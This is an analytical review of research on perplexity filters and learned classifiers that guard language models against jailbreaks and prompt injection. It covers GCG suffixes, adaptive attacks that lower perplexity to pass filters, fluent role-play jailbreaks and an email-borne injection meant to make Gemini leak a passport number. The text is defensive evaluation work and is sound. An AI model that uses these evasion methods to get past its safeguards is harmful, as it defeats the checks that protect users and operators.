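*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of filter on five open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model scored the prompts with its own token probabilities. The team ran GCG on two of the models together to produce 20-token suffixes, then tried them on all five.

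They set the whole-prompt threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English with no suffixes. For the windowed filter, they split each text into ten-token blocks and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any block in AdvBench. Neither filter could therefore flag an AdvBench request unless it had a suffix. They then measured false alarms on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval.

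| Model | Attack success with no filter | Harmless prompts flagged, whole prompt | Harmless prompts flagged, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 70% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 7.6% | 7.1% |

The windowed filter stopped every attack, and the whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on ChatGLM and none on the other models. On average, 93.7% of harmless prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues considered that rejecting every flagged prompt blocked too many harmless prompts, and suggested using the filter to trigger another defence instead.

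The false alarm rates reflect the choice of thresholds more than the quality of perplexity as a score. AdvBench contains short, plain requests, so its highest perplexity is probably a low threshold for the more varied instructions that people give a chatbot. The team also had no target false positive rate. So many attacks exceeded the thresholds that higher thresholds might have caught almost as many. However, tests by Tehabsim and colleagues on real users' prompts showed that setting a target rate does not by itself remove the problem.

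### The 2023 adaptive test

The attackers in those tests did not adapt to the filter. Jain and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who had full knowledge of the filter and made low perplexity a second goal of the search. They ran this attack on 100 AdvBench requests, with different weights on the two goals.

As the optimiser put more weight on low perplexity, the attacks soon worked no better than the same harmful requests without a suffix. At the highest weight the researchers considered usable, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Across different suffix lengths, 17% to 32% passed a filter with a ten-token window. Without a filter, 32% to 52% of these attacks succeeded on average, so the share that both passed the filter and worked may have been quite small.

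The windowed filter was harder to evade because it checks each block of ten tokens separately, so ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt cannot compensate for a strange block. A suffix can bring down the average for a whole prompt and still contain a few very improbable tokens, but it passes the windowed filter only if every block is reasonably fluent.

Jain and colleagues concluded that a perplexity filter was hard to evade even for an attacker with full knowledge of it. This surprised them, because such attackers had broken most comparable defences for image classifiers. They attributed the difference to the weakness of search methods for text, which must swap whole tokens rather than make many tiny changes at once, as attacks on images can. GCG also needed far more computation than attacks on images, and the team limited the adaptive attacker to the 513,000 model evaluations allowed in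 the original GCG experiments.

The 2023 paper warned that better search methods could change this result, and newer methods do produce fluent suffixes. Its test therefore shows how well GCG could satisfy two goals within a fixed budget, not that fluent suffixes are rare or that a patient attacker could not find one.

### How long the window should be

Jain and colleagues tested suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens and found that a ten-token window worked best on average. Results depended heavily on the lengths of both the window and the suffix, and an operator doesn't know the suffix length in advance.

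Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) ran a larger comparison on six open chat models in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. For each model, they collected 1,012 attacks from five search methods, including some that aim for fluency. They selected 1,012 harmless prompts with a similar range of perplexities to the more fluent attacks. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity distinguished attacks from harmless prompts only about as well as chance, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51.

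Windowed perplexity was still somewhat informative, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.91 at each model's best window length. That length was one token for two models, ten for three and fifteen for one. Twenty-token windows did consistently worse because they included too much of the text around the suffix. These results support starting with a window of about ten tokens, but operators should test several lengths on the scoring model they will use.

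Of the prompts for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that windowed filters flagged, between 17% and 46% had alarms only inside the suffix, and between 34% and 45% were harmless. In most of the others, either a window covering the end of the request and the start of the suffix triggered the alarm, or there were alarms on both sides of the boundary. Deleting the suffix and answering the rest of the prompt would require a more precise location.

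### Labelling each token

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, found suffixes without a fixed window. Their method labels every token as ordinary or adversarial and looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ cost(token i, label i) + λ × (number of switches) + μ × (number of adversarial labels)

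Labelling a token ordinary adds its surprisal under a language model to the total that the method minimises. Labelling it adversarial adds log₂ V, where V is the number of printable tokens, as if the attacker had picked the token at random. The penalty λ discourages changes of label between neighbouring tokens, and μ sets how readily the method uses the adversarial label.

Suppose V is 1,024, so that each adversarial label adds 10 bits to the total, with λ at 5 bits and μ at zero. Labelling a rare 12-bit word in the middle of an ordinary sentence as adversarial would reduce the total by 2 bits, but the switches before and after it would add 10, so the word keeps its ordinary label.

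Now suppose the prompt ends with five tokens of 12, 12, 9, 12 and 12 bits. They take 57 bits as ordinary text and 50 as adversarial text. Because the prompt ends there, only one switch is needed, which adds 5 bits, so the adversarial labels save 2 bits overall. The 9-bit token is also labelled adversarial, although it would look ordinary by itself, because labelling it ordinary would add two more switches.

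If λ is zero, the method judges every token separately. If λ is extremely large, it gives the whole prompt a single label, much like a whole-prompt perplexity filter.

A prompt of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, about 10³⁰, but a program doesn't have to try them all. It can use dynamic programming, which builds the best answer for a long text from the best answers for shorter ones:

1. The program reads the tokens in order and keeps two totals, the lowest cost so far if the current token is ordinary and the lowest cost so far if it is adversarial.
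2. For each new token, it updates both totals. It compares keeping the previous label with switching to the other one, and records the cheaper choice.
3. At the last token, it takes the lower total and follows the recorded choices backwards to recover all the labels.

Each token takes the same amount of computation, so the running time grows linearly with prompt length. A second version uses the same costs to calculate the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens. Both versions ignore the first token's surprisal, which is usually high because nothing comes before it.

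Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. With the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, it classified all 214 prompts correctly. At the default settings, 89% of the tokens it flagged belonged to a suffix, and it found 98% of all suffix tokens. Adjusting λ and μ raised the first figure to 99% and lowered the second to 96%. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 located the suffixes almost perfectly, but the small GPT-2 was enough to identify the prompts that had one. The small model needs less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary processor.

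The test was small and fairly easy. It produced no false alarms in 107 prompts, but the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The harmless prompts were plain requests from the same source as the attacks, and there was no separate test on code, mathematics or other languages. Hu and colleagues state that their method depends on adversarial tokens being improbable and occurring together.

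### Adding up small changes

Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed a different way to avoid a fixed window. They use entropy, which is the surprisal that a model expects, on average, from the next token before seeing it. Entropy is high when many different tokens seem plausible. Their detector first measures the typical entropy in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before the user's text. It then converts the entropy at each user token into a value z, which is positive when entropy is higher than typical, and keeps a running total:

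W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t)

The detector raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. If z is 1 for twenty tokens in a row, W rises by 20. A single z of 5 raises W by 5, but if the following values are negative, they soon cancel the increase. The last position at which W was zero is an estimate of where the suffix begins.

On the test with matched perplexities, this detector had an F1 of 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed filter on each model. For Llama 2, 80% of the prompts it flagged had alarms only inside the suffix, and the other 20% were harmless. Most of the improvement came from the running total. Applying the same total to surprisal raised F1 on Llama 2 further, from 0.82 to 0.87.

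The advantage disappeared on an attack method whose examples were not used to set the threshold. F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below windowed perplexity. Both detectors also raised far too many false alarms to block prompts on their own. In a separate test on Llama 2, the running total caught 84% of attacks at a false positive rate of 29%, and a fifteen-token window caught 82% at 37%.

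That test also shows why F1 is a poor guide for choosing a threshold. When the researchers selected harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, the threshold with the best F1 for windowed perplexity flagged every attack and 99% of the harmless prompts. If half the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, so a threshold with a high F1 can still produce a useless monitor.

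### Compressed length and characters per token

There appears to be no published test of gzip or zlib on adversarial suffixes. Gzip compresses short texts poorly, which would be a serious difficulty because a 20-token suffix is often only about 100 characters long. At this length, gzip's output is likely to be about as long as its input for both ordinary prose and gibberish, so the two get similar scores. In a longer prompt, the suffix contributes only a small part of the total score, as it does with whole-prompt perplexity.

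An operator could first give the compressor a sample of ordinary English, then count the extra bytes each prompt adds. Familiar phrases would add fewer bytes than gibberish, which might improve the score, but the method would still need testing against a small language model.

The closest published method counts characters per token. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging common neighbouring pieces of text, so ordinary words become one or two long tokens and unusual strings break into many short ones. Such a tokenizer works rather like a compressor with a prebuilt dictionary. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple cipher shifts every letter.

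Zychlinski and Kainan applied five ciphers and encodings to about 20,000 English prompts. A threshold between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, separated the originals from the encoded versions with at least 99.7% accuracy. They chose each threshold on the same prompts they used for the test. Chinese and Arabic needed an additional check because, like encoded text, they produce few characters per token.

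These results may not carry over to GCG suffixes, which the test did not include. GCG chooses from the tokenizer's vocabulary, and many of its tokens are whole words or long fragments. A suffix can therefore have an ordinary number of characters per token even though the tokens make no sense together. Perplexity scores each token in the context of the ones before it, so it detects the strange combination.

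### A perplexity filter in a product

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two perplexity rules in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding safety checks to chatbots. Both use GPT-2 Large to calculate perplexity. The first applies to prompts of more than 20 words and scores the beginning and end separately, which limits how much ordinary text can dilute a suffix's score. It flags the prompt if either score is above 1,845.65. It caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flagged 0.04% of the harmless prompts in NVIDIA's test data.

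NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attacks used to measure detection, so the filter was bound to catch 49 of them. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would catch new attacks. The false positive rate is more informative, and is far below the rates that Jain and colleagues measured with their AdvBench thresholds. In the earlier example of a million prompts a day, a rate of 0.04% would mean about 400 false alarms. If all 100 daily attacks used GCG and the filter caught 98 of them, about a fifth of its alarms would be real.

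The second rule is meant to catch long, fluent jailbreaks. It divides the length of a prompt by its perplexity and raises an alarm when the result is high. At the default threshold, it caught 31% of jailbreaks in a mixed collection and flagged 7.4% of the harmless prompts. On the same million prompts, that would be about 31 real alarms and 74,000 false ones. Long instructions in good English also score highly, and NVIDIA found many prompts resembling system prompts among the false alarms.

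NVIDIA intends both rules for English only and expects many more false alarms on other languages and on code. Its speed measurements show that a filter can take much longer than the arithmetic alone would suggest. With the recommended separate server and prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, checks averaged 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor and about two seconds on an ordinary processor. If the server fails or takes too long to reply, the library logs the failure and lets the prompt through, so an operator has to monitor the filter's availability as well as its alarms.

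## What happens when the attacker knows about the filter

A perplexity filter limits how strange a prompt can look, but it places no limit on what the prompt asks for. It can therefore stop every attack only if every attack that works also looks strange. Let A be the set of prompts that make the model comply with a harmful request, s(x) the score of a prompt x, and τ the threshold. The filter stops all of A only if:

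s(x) > τ for every x in A

A fluent jailbreak can get past a perplexity filter, and people had written many of them before anyone proposed the filter. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged in 2023 that their method would not apply to attacks with the same perplexity as human writing.

The filter could still be useful if automated search rarely found fluent attacks. Many such attacks probably exist. By the earlier estimate, about 10³⁰ strings of 20 tokens resemble ordinary English. If only one in 10¹⁸ of them worked as a suffix, there would still be about a trillion attacks. This count doesn't show how hard they are to find, so researchers have to measure that by letting an attacker adapt to the filter. In the 2023 adaptive test by Jain and colleagues, attacks lost most of their power as their perplexity fell. This suggested that fluent attacks were very hard to find, but later tests did not support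 that conclusion.

### The Purple Problem

In place of harm, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) uses an unambiguous test in which an output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise. The defender tries to stop the model from ever producing the word, and the attacker tries to make the model produce it.

They chose to forbid a single word because a defence against jailbreaks can fail in two ways. Its definition of harmful output may be wrong, so that the system permits something it should forbid, or the definition may be right but the system fails to enforce it. Most jailbreak tests mix the two, so an attack's success can depend on a debatable judgement about whether the answer was harmful. With a single forbidden word the definition is exact, so every failure is a failure of enforcement.

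The researchers used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions that contain the word "purple", such as one about which basketball team wears purple. They then trained three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each to answer without using the word. On the 285 test questions, the trained models avoided it every time, up from at most 15% of the time before training. With GCG suffixes added to the questions, the trained models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

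Adding a perplexity filter seemed to solve the problem. It separated prompts with GCG suffixes from natural questions perfectly. The team then adapted the attacks to the filter and measured how often the whole system still prevented the word:

| Model | Attacks stopped, ordinary GCG suffixes | Attacks stopped, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 6.7% |
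| Llama 2 | 100% | 24.2% |

Almost all of the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any of the natural questions, even though they still contained GCG suffixes as strange as before. Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt failed to reveal these suffixes. Since the filter could have caught very few of these prompts, the 24.2% for Llama 2 probably consists mostly of attacks that failed against the model itself.

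Kim and colleagues concluded that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped the adapted attacks. This is a little too strong, because the prompts had such low perplexity compared with the natural questions that an alarm for unusually low values would have caught many of them. NVIDIA's rule, which divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, also flags low perplexity, but it flags 7.4% of harmless prompts. An attacker who knew the upper and lower limits could also write prompts whose perplexity falls between them.

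The other two input defences in the study did little better against adapted attacks. Having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the model stopped between 10% and 38% of the attacks, and giving the model examples of refusals stopped at most 7%. Searching the output for "purple" enforces the rule perfectly because it checks for the forbidden word itself, whereas perplexity measures a property of the input that the original attacks happened to have.

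The exact percentages may not carry over to real jailbreaks, because making a model say one word is probably easier than making it answer a harmful request fully and accurately. The filter also scored whole prompts, so the study does not show how well a windowed filter would have done.

### A windowed filter built from a trillion tokens

Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested a windowed filter against jailbreak attacks on models with real safety training. The filter scores text with a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it, using counts of neighbouring pairs in a trillion tokens of text. It computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens and rejects text that scores above 38,276, a threshold the researchers chose so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

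The threshold is so high partly because the bigram model has very little context to predict from and because scores vary more in short windows. It corresponds to an average surprisal of 15.2 bits per token, or about 122 bits for the eight-token window. If seven tokens have 8 bits each and the eighth has 30, the total is only 86 bits, so the window passes even though the model gave the eighth token a probability of about one in a billion. The filter has to allow tokens like this because harmless text contains them too.

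The filter worked well against attackers who ignored it. Gibberish attacks almost never succeeded with the filter in place, while fluent attacks succeeded nearly as often as before. The researchers then adapted the attacks so that their text stayed within the filter's limit. They did this for GCG and for random search, a method that makes random changes to an attack string and keeps the ones that help. The table gives average success rates across the models they attacked:

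| Attack | Success with no filter | Success when adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| Random search | 89% | 82% |

When the attacks were adapted to the filter, GCG kept about 86% of its success rate and random search kept 92%. The filter therefore gave the models hardly any protection against an adaptive attacker, although it worked well against a static one. These figures are for a bigram model, which scores adjacent pairs and doesn't measure whether the whole string makes sense. A neural scoring model uses more context and might catch some of the attacks that the bigram model passed.

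### Why the 2023 result did not last

The 2023 adaptive test by Jain and colleagues measured how well GCG could balance low perplexity against attack success. Passing a filter is easier, because a prompt only has to score below a fixed perplexity threshold. GCG could therefore fail the test even if many working attacks scored below that threshold.

The choice of attack also matters far more than the 2023 test could show. With the bigram filter in place, random search succeeded 82% of the time and GCG 24%. The filter reduced their success rates by only 7 and 4 percentage points, respectively. A developer who tested the filter with GCG alone would have greatly underestimated the risk.

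Different thresholds explain part of the difference between the studies. The windowed filter in the 2023 study flagged about 9% of harmless prompts, while the bigram filter was set to flag 0.1%. A stricter bigram filter would presumably stop more of the adapted attacks, but one that flagged 9% of harmless prompts would be too disruptive to use for blocking.

The newer results for text also match earlier ones for images, where attackers had defeated detectors even when the details were secret. Jain and colleagues cited theoretical work implying that a strong detector should be as hard to build as a model that resists attacks.

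*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against a search method that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. Learned detectors are also vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), such attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these detectors.

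### What a simple filter is still good for

Boreiko and colleagues still consider a limit on perplexity useful, mainly as a common rule for comparing attacks. Researchers often report success rates for attacks that differ greatly in fluency and the computation they need. A high success rate means less if the attack text is obvious gibberish, because even a basic filter would stop it. The threat model that Boreiko and colleagues use (the rules for what an attacker may do) therefore sets a minimum fluency and a maximum amount of computation.

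A bigram model suits this purpose better than a neural one because its fixed table of counts gives a prompt the same score whichever model is the target. If each chat model scored prompts with its own probabilities, attacks on different models would face different filters.

The scores are also easy to explain. When the filter raises an alarm, an analyst can see which pairs of tokens caused it and look up how often each occurs in the corpus. The researchers used this to study the attacks and found that effective ones rely on rare pairs. Some of these pairs never occur in the corpus, while others come mostly from particular kinds of text, such as code.

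A bigram filter needs very little computation. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs, so a table with eight bytes per pair would take up at most about 8 gigabytes. The filter scores a token by looking up two counts, without a neural network. An operator who only wants to remove unmodified GCG suffixes could run such a filter on an ordinary server.

### Jailbreaks that were never unusual

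Some attackers don't need to adapt to the filter. The 2026 audit *Breaking the Assumptions* tested six defences that act on the prompt or the conversation, including a perplexity filter that flagged none of the fluent jailbreaks. For the single-prompt tests, the researchers ran 100 jailbreaks on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the jailbreaks came from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and they used role-play, invented scenarios and similar devices. Before examining the results, the researchers wrote down the assumption behind each defence and what the data would look like if fluent attacks violated it. They predicted that the perplexity filter would raise almost no alarms at any threshold, and it raised none.

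The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each run on six models at five thresholds. No alarms on 100 independent prompts would still be consistent with a true alarm rate of about 3%. The 346 successful jailbreaks average about 69 per threshold, and the success rates for each model imply that 260 of them were on IBM's Granite 4.1.

The audit also tested a different detector from the one it was meant to assess. Alon and Kamfonas scored whole prompts by perplexity, with or without length as a second input. The audit used what it calls a token-ratio detector, with a sliding window of ten tokens, the same length as in the 2023 tests by Jain and colleagues, and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The paper doesn't define the ratio, name the scoring model or report any perplexity values. It mentions 803 records that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered without any score above the threshold, but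 doesn't explain how this is consistent with the detector never raising an alarm.

The researchers also ran no harmless prompts through the filter. They say that the jailbreaks scored at or below the normal range and that no threshold could work. Both claims are plausible, but they give no measurements for either. The original study is better evidence on this point, since its classifier missed every hand-written jailbreak in the test.

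Erase-and-Check, another defence in the audit, helps show why windows don't solve the problem. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and checks whether what remains is harmful, which should expose a request hidden behind a suffix. Attacks succeeded 13.16% of the time whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. These jailbreaks spread their effect over the whole text, so they contain no short, strange passage that a window could detect.

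The attackers in the audit used prompts already in circulation and did not know which defence they faced, so the audit can't show how much an adaptive attacker gains by knowing about a perplexity filter. It does suggest that an attacker with a fluent jailbreak may pass the filter without knowing it exists.

### Three reasons why a filter misses an attack

An attack can pass a filter because the attacker made it less unusual, because it was never unusual, or because the operator set a high threshold to avoid blocking harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold has a different effect in each case:

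| Why the attack passed | Where its score lies | Effect of a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker made it less unusual | Below the score of the original attack | May catch it until the attacker adapts again |
| It was in ordinary language from the start | In the normal range for harmless prompts | Flags harmless prompts about as often as attacks |
| The threshold is high to spare users | Above most harmless prompts, but under the threshold | Catches it and raises more false alarms |

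Attacks in ordinary language are the hardest for a perplexity filter to detect. If their scores have the same distribution as those of harmless prompts, the detection rate d equals the false positive rate f at every threshold. Precision then equals π, the share of all prompts that are attacks, so a flagged prompt is no more likely to be an attack than one picked at random.

A high threshold lets an attacker use prompts with much higher perplexity. Suppose the average surprisal of harmless prompts follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 5 bits per token and a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold that flags 5% of them is about 7.5 bits, a perplexity of 177, while one that flags only 0.1% is about 9.6 bits, a perplexity of 795.

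A model's probabilities for all strings of n tokens add up to 1, so at most Tⁿ of those strings can have a perplexity of T or less. For a suffix of 20 tokens, raising the threshold from 177 to 795 multiplies this maximum by about 10¹³. Most of the additional strings would be useless to an attacker, but the attacker can search among far more candidates. The operator accepts this because the higher threshold produces one-fiftieth as many false alarms.

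More than one of these reasons can apply to the same attack. The adapted attacks on the bigram filter passed partly because the researchers had changed them and partly because the threshold was high enough to pass 99.9% of natural text. Short windows and a lower threshold would make such attacks harder to build, but would do little to stop a role-play prompt in good English.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

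A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Jain and colleagues argue that a defence has value if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, because GCG already needs a lot. They regard resistance to an attacker with full knowledge as an ideal more than a requirement, since companies can keep their models and monitors secret. Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its safety training directly, without a jailbreak. Alon and Kamfonas likewise thought it useful to test attacks made with modest resources, since some real attackers would have no more. Their attack prompts took 50 hours to generate on one data-centre graphics processor, or about 45 minutes for each harmful request.

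The results from Boreiko and colleagues suggest that a loose filter adds little to this cost. If each attempt has a probability p of success, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. The filter raised this average from about 3.6 to 4.2 for GCG, an increase of 17%, and by 9% for random search. Adapting to the filter may also require more computation per attempt, but even doubling the computation for a 45-minute attack would add only about $1.50 at $2 per hour.

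The Purple Problem shows that a defence can make attacks much harder and still fail. On one model, GCG found a working suffix of 20 tokens in 100 steps before any defensive training. After training against the forbidden word, it needed 100 tokens and 500 steps, and after further training on adversarial suffixes it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. Under that last attack, the model avoided the word in only 8.7% of tests. Passing the perplexity filter took much less effort, and Kim and colleagues remarked that their adapted attacks were simple.

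Keeping the filter secret probably helps less than it seems. Kim and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the system because attacks developed on one model often work on others. Similarly, a prompt that scores as ordinary on one scoring model will usually score as ordinary on another, because both were trained on ordinary text. An attacker also needs to find only one working prompt, which they can then reuse or publish.

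How much the extra effort matters to an attacker depends on the model behind the filter. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Granite 4.1 complied with 56 of the 100 jailbreaks when it had no defence. An attacker would have no reason to compute a suffix for that model, so a perplexity filter would not make it harder to attack. Four of the other models refused all 100 prompts, which makes optimised suffixes more attractive and a filter more useful. Attacks that spread a request over several fluent messages still succeeded against those four models between 5% and 76% of the time. A filter is most dependable against people who run published attack code without changing it. A GCG suffix is also good evidence of a user's intent, since hardly anyone types one by accident.

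## How cheap filters compare with learned classifiers

A learned classifier might recognise the attacks written in ordinary English that a perplexity filter misses. To find out how much better the classifier is, researchers have to run both on the same attacks and count the false alarms of each.

### Perplexity and prompted classifiers on Gemini 1.5

Google's researchers tested Gemini this way in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025). In the scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the user's passport number to the attacker.

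Three automated methods generated the attacker's instructions. In Actor Critic and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a language model drafts and revises the text, so it reads as fluent English. Beam Search starts with a readable instruction and adds random tokens to the end, much like GCG.

The team compared a perplexity filter with two classifiers that prompt a language model. The retrieved-data classifier prompts a separate model to check for an injection in Gemini's response and the material it retrieved. In most tests this model was ShieldGemma, which is trained to detect harmful content. Self-reflection prompts Gemini itself with a similar question. To count false alarms, the team combined each of 1,000 spam emails that had no injected instructions with ten different requests.

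| Detector | Gemini 1.5 model | Actor Critic caught | Beam Search caught | TAP caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Flash | 0% | 75% | 0% | 1% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Flash | 64% | 71% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-reflection | Flash | 65% | 69% | 88% | 0% |
| Perplexity | Pro | 0% | 69% | 0% | 1% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Pro | 98% | 96% | 96% | 31% |
| Self-reflection | Pro | 100% | 100% | 99% | 2% |

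The perplexity filter caught most of the Beam Search attacks but none of the fluent attacks. In a separate comparison of window lengths, the team got the best results with 20 tokens, twice the length that worked best for Jain and colleagues.

On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the retrieved-data classifier caught nearly every attack but also flagged 31% of the harmless emails. On Flash, it flagged harmless emails more often than it flagged Actor Critic or Beam Search attacks, so an alarm made either attack less likely. It also caught slightly fewer Beam Search attacks than the perplexity filter did.

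The choice of harmless emails probably explains much of this, since spam often resembles the harmful content that ShieldGemma learned to detect. In a separate experiment with Gemma 2, an open model, ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on authentic emails. The classifier also had no adjustable threshold and gave a positive verdict whenever "yes" was more probable than "no". The researchers suggest that a threshold on those probabilities could be calibrated to a target false positive rate. Without that calibration, the classifier's detection rates are not comparable with those of a filter held to a 1% rate.

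Self-reflection allows a much fairer comparison because its false positive rates were close to 1%. It caught at least 65% of every type of attack on Flash and nearly all of them on Pro. It raised no false alarms on Flash, although a sample of 1,000 distinct emails can only show that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Its main weakness in this test was sensitivity to wording, with detection rates ranging from 23% to 82% across three descriptions of prompt injection.

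### Adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0

For Gemini 2.0, the team also tested attackers who adapted to each defence. The attacker's instructions were now in a calendar event, and the aim was still to obtain a passport number. The team searched for static attacks against Gemini with no defence and for adaptive attacks with the defence switched on. An attack succeeded if Gemini disclosed the number and the detector raised no alarm. For each attack method, the team reported the success rate of the best instructions that method found, using conversations that were not part of the search.

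They also added a user-instruction classifier, which compares Gemini's proposed action with the user's request and never receives the untrusted text.

| Defence | Actor Critic, adaptive | Beam Search, adaptive | TAP, adaptive | Best static attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 75% | 68% | 62% | 99.8% (TAP) |
| Self-reflection | 55% | 66% | 26% | 44% (Actor Critic) |
| Retrieved-data classifier | 5% | 15% | 11% | 68% (Actor Critic) |
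| User-instruction classifier | 0% | 0.4% | 3% | 0.4% (Beam Search and TAP) |

Without a defence, all three attack methods succeeded at least 97% of the time. With the perplexity filter in place, the static TAP attack still succeeded almost every time.

In 8 of 24 cases across the study's eight defences, adaptive attacks did worse than static ones, even though an adaptive attacker has more information. The researchers suspect that the defences made the search for a working attack harder without making Gemini safer. An automated attack improves its text by checking whether each change brings it closer to success. If a detector blocks nearly every attempt, a promising change and a useless one may produce the same result, leaving the search little to guide it. Instructions written for the undefended model can still get through, because that search had clearer feedback. Researchers have seen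 a similar effect in image classifiers, where it is called gradient obfuscation.

A real attacker can try both static and adaptive attacks and keep whichever works better, so the retrieved-data classifier looks much weaker than its adaptive results suggest. Its highest figure is 68%, from a static attack, which is slightly worse than the 66% for self-reflection.

The static Beam Search attack succeeded 98% of the time against the perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0, although a similar filter had caught 69–75% of Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5. The two results use different measures as well as different models. The earlier one is an average over many sets of instructions, while the later one is for the single best set. If a filter catches each of ten independent attempts with a probability of 75%, the chance that at least one gets through is:

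1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

An average detection rate can therefore be high even when the filter gives little protection against someone who can test several versions.

The comparison on Gemini 2.0 is still somewhat unfair to the perplexity filter, because the researchers set its threshold for 1% false positives but did not measure how often the retrieved-data and user-instruction classifiers flagged harmless requests in this test. The retrieved-data classifier may look strong partly because it blocks too much. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attackers also defeated most of the published learned defences.

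### Checking the action instead of the text

The user-instruction classifier did best because it compares the user's request with Gemini's proposed action, and the attacker cannot freely rewrite either. If the user asks for a summary of a calendar event and Gemini proposes to write a passport number into the event's description, the action does not fit the request, however the attacker phrased the instructions. The input to the other three detectors included text that the attacker had written and could keep changing until it passed. To mislead the user-instruction classifier, the attacker must make Gemini propose an action that the classifier accepts. Searching the output for the forbidden word worked in the Purple Problem for much the same reason.

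The classifier works less well when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. If a user asks Gemini to forward work emails to another account, an attacker may only need to change the address, because forwarding email still fits the request. Broad requests such as "deal with my inbox" are probably even harder, because they make many actions plausible. The classifier also depends on the user being honest, so it doesn't help against a jailbreak in which the user is the attacker.

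Legitimate actions can also look unrelated to a request, and Google did not measure how often the classifier would block them. Every test involved a single extra action with an obviously harmful purpose. The researchers warn that the classifiers probably fit this simple setting too closely and may do worse against attacks that need several steps.

### A linear classifier against Prompt Guard 2

Each prompted classifier adds a call to a language model, while a linear n-gram classifier needs far less computation. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (March 2026), Corll trained a linear classifier on 5,000 prompts to detect prompt injection, using sequences of three to five characters as features. It beat the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, a well-known neural detector from Meta, by a wide margin, though Corll used Prompt Guard 2 without further training.

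| Measure on 524 test prompts | Linear classifier | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Detection rate | 96.0% | 44.4% |
| False positive rate | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| Precision | 0.885 | 0.887 |
| Median time per prompt | 0.13 ms | 49 ms |

The linear classifier caught more than twice as many attacks as Prompt Guard 2 but flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts. Each detector used its default threshold, so the table does not show how many attacks Prompt Guard 2 would have caught at the linear classifier's false positive rate of 11.2%. Neither threshold would suit a service that blocks every flagged prompt. In the earlier example of a million prompts a day with 100 attacks, the linear classifier would produce about 112,000 false alarms a day and Prompt Guard 2 about 51,000.

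Corll attributes the result mainly to the training data. Public collections of attacks often differ from collections of harmless prompts in language, length, topic and format. A linear classifier can use any of these differences to separate the two groups, even differences unrelated to attacks. Corll matches attacks with similar harmless prompts to remove these shortcuts. The training set has 32 cells, one for each combination of eight attack types and four languages, and Corll found suitable data for 31 of them.

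A simplified example shows how matching changes a classifier. Suppose the word "password" occurs in 30% of the training attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts, and the classifier weights each word by the logarithm of this ratio:

w = ln(0.30 / 0.01) ≈ 3.4

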